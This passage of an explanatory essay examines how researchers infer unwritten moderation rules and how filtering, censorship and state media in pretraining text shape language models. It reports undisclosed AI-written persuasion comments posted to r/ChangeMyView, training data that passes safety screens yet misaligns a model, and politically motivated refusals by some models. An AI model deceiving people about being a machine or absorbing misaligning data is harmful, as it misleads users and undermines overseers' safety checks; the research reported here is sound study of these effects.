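Only pairs whose two versions get different verdicts count for or against a distinction. Suppose moderators treat both versions alike in 26 pairs, remove only the insult to a member in 13 and remove only the insult to a politician in one. If the target made no difference, each of the 14 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a result at least this lopsided would occur about twice in 1,000 tests. The researcher could conclude that the moderators distinguish between the targets. If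 moderators treated both versions alike in nearly all the pairs, "no insults" would be the better rule.

This test needs few cases because moderators judge all of them. It measures P(removed | *x*, reviewed), whereas in a live community a moderator has to notice a post before removing it. In the running example, moderators remove 9 percent of violations and hardly any acceptable comments, so a live experiment would need about 85 comments of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If moderators judged every comment, ten pairs would usually be enough.

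A moderator judging an invented comment doesn't have to deal with an angry author afterwards, and may be stricter or more principled than usual. It is also hard to change only one feature of a comment. An insult to a politician is about politics, so a community that dislikes political discussion might remove it for that reason rather than for the insult. Testing insults to other people, such as athletes and film stars, would help separate the two explanations.

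Researchers can also look for approximate pairs among existing posts. *Linguistic Characteristics of Censorable Language on SinaWeibo* (2018) compared censored and uncensored posts that contained the same sensitive keywords, to see what else distinguished them. This method doesn't require moderators or new posts, and it rules out the keyword as the explanation. The posts can still differ in many other ways, including how many people saw them.

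### Decisions after a rule change

An inferred rule should also predict decisions that moderators have not yet made. The Chinese experiment partly tested this, since the researchers developed their theory from posts from 2011 and applied it to events in 2013. A change of rule makes the test harder, because a model that has learned only what moderators used to remove will make wrong predictions.

Suppose a community that bans memes starts to allow them on Fridays. Before the change takes effect, a researcher records two predictions. A classifier trained on old removals predicts that moderators will keep removing memes every day. A model that applies the written rules predicts that removals will stop on Fridays and continue on other days. If moderators remove 40 percent of memes from Monday to Thursday and 3 percent on Fridays, the second prediction is right. If they keep removing memes on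 Fridays, they are still enforcing the old rule.

Suitable rule changes are common. At the rate Leibmann and Weld found, about 14 of their 5,225 subreddits would make one on a typical day. Such a study would need the text of the removed posts and the date of each change. The public logs of Lemmy, which Samory, Pamfile and colleagues used for a similar test on unfamiliar rules, often provide both.

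The researcher should compare similar posts before and after the change instead of counting removals, because announcing a rule can change who takes part, as Matias's experiment on r/science showed. It also helps to follow a similar community that kept its old rules, because a drop in removals might just mean that an active moderator was away that month.

China's rules for the press have changed too. In *China's Media Censorship*, Tai (2014) examined 1,403 secret directives and found that the propaganda authorities gradually banned fewer reports and gave more guidance on how to cover the news. A model trained on the earlier directives would presumably have predicted too many bans.

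### Planted rules

A researcher can test the inference method by hiding a known rule in simulated data and checking whether the method finds it. Earlier sections described such tests with simulated mazes and medical records, and the same test is possible for moderation. The researcher would take real comments, choose a rule, and simulate who reports violations, which reports moderators read, and how often they make mistakes. The method would receive only the resulting removed and surviving comments.

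The simulation should also include communities without the rule, to measure how often the method finds one that isn't there. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 communities that ban politics and 100 that allow politics but where political comments attract more reports. The method finds a ban in 60 of the first group and 15 of the second, so it is four times as likely to find a ban where one exists as where none does. If the researcher initially gave a real community a 10 percent chance of banning politics, a positive result would raise that to only about 31 percent.

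A planted rule tests a method only under the conditions the researcher simulates. If reports in real communities come from feuds between members, but the simulation scatters them at random, the method will look better than it is. Running the simulation with several reporting patterns would show how much this matters.

Occasionally, researchers can check their inferences against an actual list of rules. King and colleagues had inferred which words triggered automatic review by looking for words that were common in held posts and rare in the rest. While setting up their own forum, they found an April 2013 keyword list that a software company offered its customers. It included every word they had inferred, except those connected with later events. This is good evidence that the inferred words were correct, but it doesn't show how many banned words they had missed, since 1,200 posts can contain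 only some of them.

### The ethics of probing

A university ethics board approved the Chinese experiment in advance, and King and colleagues also set themselves a rule to avoid disturbing the system they were studying wherever possible. They wrote posts that resembled what was already online, and nobody seems to have noticed them. Asking a software company's support staff for advice was also safer than interviewing censors in secret, which can endanger the people interviewed. In such an experiment, a stranger might still reply to a planted post about a protest and attract the authorities' attention.

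On Reddit, the experiment would mainly burden members and volunteer moderators. If a researcher posted 85 insults in the example community, moderators would remove about eight, and the other 77 would stay up. Some of those would hurt people, and others would start arguments. Newcomers might also conclude that the community allows insults, so the experiment could weaken the norm it was meant to measure.

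Deceptive posts can do damage even when they are polite. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had spent months posting undisclosed AI-written comments there to study persuasion. The subreddit's rules forbade this, and many members were angry to learn that they had been arguing with a machine.

Getting the moderators' agreement beforehand solves part of the problem. They could agree to receive test posts sometime in the next few months without knowing which posts are tests. The members would still not have agreed, and telling them would probably change what they report. That is a good reason to limit live tests to harmless violations, such as comments that only say thanks, and to wait a few days before deleting any that the moderators haven't removed.

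Most questions don't require a live test. Matched pairs can show what moderators object to without exposing members to test material, and a private subreddit with a copy of the community's AutoModerator settings can show what the filters catch. A live test is needed mainly to learn what members report, and a researcher could first ask them which of several example comments they would report.

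## Training language models on filtered text

Large language models also learn from surviving posts, but from across the whole web. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Moderators have already removed some posts from that text, and the people who build the collection then filter it again. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sensitive personal details and sexual and other "not safe for work" material.

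The builders' filter can change the text much more than the moderators' removals do. In the running example, moderators remove 54 of the 600 violations and leave 546. Suppose a filter then catches 80 percent of those 546 and mistakenly catches 5 percent of the acceptable comments. It discards 437 violations and 470 acceptable comments, and violations fall from 5.5 to 1.2 percent of the text. Most of the missing violations were removed under the builders' standards, not the community's. If the rule is a local one, such as a ban on jokes, the filter probably won't target it, and the training text will contain almost as many jokes as members posted.

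### Absence, labels and discussion

What a model can learn about a rule depends on whether and how the forbidden thing appears in its training text. There are three main cases.

When a kind of post is missing from the training text, a language model can learn that members don't write it, but not whether a rule or a lack of interest stops them. Gerard and Volkova's training on typical replies has this limitation.

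Training text can include violations labelled as forbidden, for example by marking removed comments as removed or by adding a toxicity score after every sentence. These labels distinguish what is forbidden from what is merely rare. But somebody has to keep the violations, and the model will learn any mistakes in the labels.

**The training text includes people discussing the rule.** A member tells a newcomer not to post spoilers, or a moderator's explanation stays up below the placeholder for a removed comment. Someone banned from one forum complains on another, where the first forum's moderators can't delete the complaint.

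Filtered text can reveal more than the survivorship problem suggests, because people discuss the rules. Moderators who remove spoilers can leave up a reminder such as "no spoilers here, please", which breaks no rule. A reminder can also be much stronger evidence of a rule than the absence of spoilers. As calculated in an earlier section, if 10,000 posts would contain one spoiler on average without a rule, finding none favours a rule by only 2.7 to 1. If a forum with the rule has a 60 percent chance of containing at least one reminder in 10,000 posts, and a forum without the rule has a 1 percent chance of containing something similar, finding a reminder favours the rule by 60 to 1.

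Discussion is still an incomplete record of a group's rules. People talk most about rules that others break or dispute, so they may never mention a norm that everyone follows. People who complain about a ban may misstate the reason for it. Filters can also remove the discussion, because a comment explaining why a slur is offensive often contains the slur.

The closest experimental evidence concerns AI behaviour, not forums. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than just filtering out talk of misbehaving ones did. Some of these documents showed an AI reasoning through a high-stakes decision and choosing well, so either the good examples or the reasons given could have caused the improvement.

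### What filters remove besides their target

Early studies found that filters also removed harmless text, and that some groups lost more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, report that Dodge and colleagues (2021) linked the filtering of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, to fewer terms for groups that face discrimination. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that making models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that a filter designed to keep text resembling an approved sample favoured school newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas.

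Reddit users' votes have influenced which pages these quality filters keep. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier describe OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The builders of GPT-3 used it, along with Wikipedia and books, to train a classifier, which then excluded pages too unlike these sources from the model's training data.

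Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each, from August 2024. They counted how many mentions of identifiable people each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
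| Word list used for C4 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed more mentions of women than of men. Part of the difference comes from what the filters were meant to catch, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. But some matches had nothing to do with harm, such as "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for the hate-speech list.

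The filters also often flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences the FastText classifier flagged, so two builders who both say they removed toxic text may have removed mostly different sentences.

Quality filters removed far more text but were poor at removing toxicity. The filter based on OpenWebText kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. The share of flagged sentences therefore rose by about a quarter.

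### Censored encyclopedias

In China, government censorship filters text before model builders collect it, adding to any filtering they do themselves. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared models trained on two Chinese-language encyclopedias. The government blocks Chinese Wikipedia but doesn't control its contents. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, and for sensitive subjects such as national leaders it accepts only government media as sources. Baidu Baike was about 16 times as large as Chinese Wikipedia, which makes it attractive as training data. The pretraining text for *YuLan* (2024), a later language model, included it.

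The two models were word embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together. For each political word *t*, the researchers calculated

score(*t*) = mean similarity to positive words − mean similarity to negative words.

They did this with two sets of words. One came from the themes of Party propaganda and contrasted stability and prosperity with chaos and decline. The other was a general list of words of praise and criticism. The table shows the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike's associations were less favourable than Wikipedia's, and 0.8 counts as a large difference.

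| Subject | Propaganda themes | General praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The two measures give consistent results for democracy and for the Party. Freedom and collective action look worse in Baidu Baike only when the comparison uses propaganda themes.

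Dissidents and activists are an exception. On the general list, Baidu Baike's associations with them were, if anything, more favourable than Wikipedia's. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contained too little about these people for the model to form strong associations. Although Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 names. When the researchers tried to create a Baidu Baike entry for Wu'erkaixi, a well-known activist, the site returned an error. Removing nearly everything about a person may therefore leave a model without clear associations for them, although the censors presumably wanted negative ones.

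The researchers then used the embeddings to classify news headlines as positive or negative. They trained classifiers on the same few thousand labelled headlines, varying only the embeddings, and tested them on headlines about the political subjects. With the best type of classifier, accuracy was 82.8 percent for Baidu Baike and 81.6 percent for Wikipedia, but the errors differed in ways that comparing overall accuracy alone would not reveal. One Baidu-based classifier labelled "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" negative, while its Wikipedia counterpart and the human annotators labelled it positive.

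The comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship because the two encyclopedias have different contributors, who know different things and may censor themselves. Yang and Roberts treat Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, though Wikipedia has also lost many readers and contributors because of the block.

### State media in web text

Governments also add text to the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for Chinese state-coordinated news. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of CulturaX's Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government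 or news site, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

The researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on news articles scripted by the government. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also shifted the answers, but by less.

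Tests of commercial models are consistent with this. When GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. In a comparison of 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to portray its government in the local language relative to English. The models in these tests are old, but Waight and colleagues report that the language comparisons held up with the newest models at the time of publication.

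These experiments measured the effect of adding state media but not of removing criticism, and in practice the two occur together. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the problem for Russian. Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so web text on them reflects "legal suppression of the alternatives" rather than a consensus. The model's builders therefore filtered Russian text by topic. This keeps a biased sample out of the model, but it can't restore the opinions that people were afraid to publish. Filtering also removes more text when state media make up much of a language's web text. State media's share reaches 17.8 percent for Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

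Models also decline to discuss topics for reasons other than missing text. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8 percent. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused much less often in English. They did refuse less in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

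Pan and Xu conclude that Chinese companies probably restrict their models to comply with regulations, which require approval before release. The comparison can't show at which stage they do this, because removing sensitive material from both the Chinese and the English training text could produce the same pattern as training the model to refuse. Some apparent refusals may also be ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its count includes answers in which a model said it did not know the politician in question.

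### Whether toxic text helps

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to training data, although removing it seems an obvious way to make a model avoid toxic language. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 the same and varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent.

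They then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful answers, further training on example answers, direct preference optimisation (described earlier), and steering. Steering finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' responses to prompts from the Toxigen benchmark, as rated by Perspective from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

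| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on both C4 and 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering left it less toxic than strong steering left the C4-only model, and damaged its predictions much less. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

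Li and colleagues attribute this to how models represent concepts. A network has to fit many concepts into limited space, and one that rarely appears in the training data may overlap with others. When it does, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated abilities. With more toxic examples, the model represents toxicity along a more distinct direction. Classifier results support this explanation, since simple classifiers detected toxic text better when they read the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan data.

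The model first saw toxic 4chan text without labels, and the researchers used labelled examples afterwards to find the steering direction. They also tried labelling the training text during pretraining, with either a toxicity score or a short description. This cut toxicity on Toxigen to 22.0 and 19.0 respectively, but on a second benchmark toxicity fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

These are small models, and Perspective's toxicity scores don't reflect any particular community's standards. Adding 4chan data also added slang, arguments and more text overall, any of which might have contributed to the results. After strong steering, the model trained with 4chan data also seemed slightly more resistant to deliberate attacks. Of 200 attacks, 38.5 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent for the model trained without it, but a difference of 15 attacks could be chance.

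### Facts and dispositions

Leaving text out of the training data works better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter searched each document for terms from a list. The stronger version discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, used only for the final stage of training, a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them.

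The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests but scored near chance on one of two tests of dangerous biology. They still lacked most of this knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. But if a prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it.

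O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts found in few documents, but not dispositions such as rudeness, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. They tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content, and found that these didn't consistently resist harmful retraining better than models trained on unfiltered text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is more optimistic. Its experiments concern dangerous capabilities, but it hypothesises that the results extend to filtering for a model's character and motives.

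Following a community's rules probably takes both a disposition, such as respect for others, and factual knowledge, such as knowing that a respelled word is a slur or that a phrase is a taunt aimed at newcomers. Even a polite model may let a respelled slur through if it has never seen the respelling. Moderators could supply such facts in the prompt, because models trained on filtered text can use information they are given.

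Filters can also miss harmful text that contains nothing obviously forbidden. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a program that predicts which examples will have this effect. The researchers applied it to a set of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter. Training GPT-4.1 on the full set raised its misalignment score by 0.13, while training it on the set without the examples the program found suspicious raised the score by 0.09. But training on a random half raised the score by 0.21, so the 0.04 improvement may be mostly noise.

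### Predicting everyday norms

Models trained on filtered text nevertheless predict many unwritten norms very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to predict the average rating for each case.

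| Model | Average error | Participants it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. A participant who doesn't mind cursing in a bar counts as inaccurate, even if they know that most people disapprove of it. The participants could also answer only in whole numbers, although rounding the models' answers changed little. Even so, an average error below one point on a ten-point scale is impressive, and these models are all more than a year old.

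People have written about manners in advice columns, novels and complaints for centuries. A model can learn that shouting in church is rude without examples of anyone doing it, because its training text probably includes many remarks about it.

The errors suggest where text is a poor guide. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, but people rated it 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private and possibly disruptive activity. Perhaps hardly anyone writes that reading a hymn book in church is fine. All four models also rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, possibly because films and books show so much of it. The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging their answers would remove only some of the errors.

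### The rules of a single community

A language model that does well on national norms may not do well on the rules of one subreddit. A lot of text discusses how to behave at a job interview, but few people outside r/fantasyfootball have discussed where its members may ask for advice about their teams. This difference is consistent with ChatGPT's poor results on r/fantasyfootball and with GPT-5.2's better results on civility rules than on rules about low-effort comments.

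A version of Strimling and colleagues' experiment could test this directly. Members of 15 subreddits would rate the same 40 kinds of comment, and a model would predict each subreddit's average rating. The average error alone would be misleading. Suppose members of 14 subreddits give a 7 to a comment that only says thanks, and members of the fifteenth, which removes such comments, give it a 2. A model that predicts 7 for every subreddit has an average error of 0.33. That is half GPT-4.5's error on everyday situations, although the model's predictions show no knowledge of any particular community.

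To measure local knowledge, the researcher should first subtract each comment type's average across all the subreddits:

local difference = rating in this subreddit − average rating in all 15.

The average here is 6.67, so the local difference is −4.67 in the subreddit that dislikes thanks and 0.33 in each of the others. A model that gives the same answer for every subreddit predicts a local difference of zero for each, so it explains none of the variation.

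The researcher could also vary the text given to the model: only the subreddit's name, a sample of surviving comments, the same sample plus some removed comments labeled as removed, or threads in which members discuss the rules. Using subreddits founded after the model was trained would ensure that its training data didn't include anything about them. Comparing the threads with an equal amount of ordinary surviving comments would show whether the model learns unwritten rules better from members' discussion of them than from examples of what moderators leave up.
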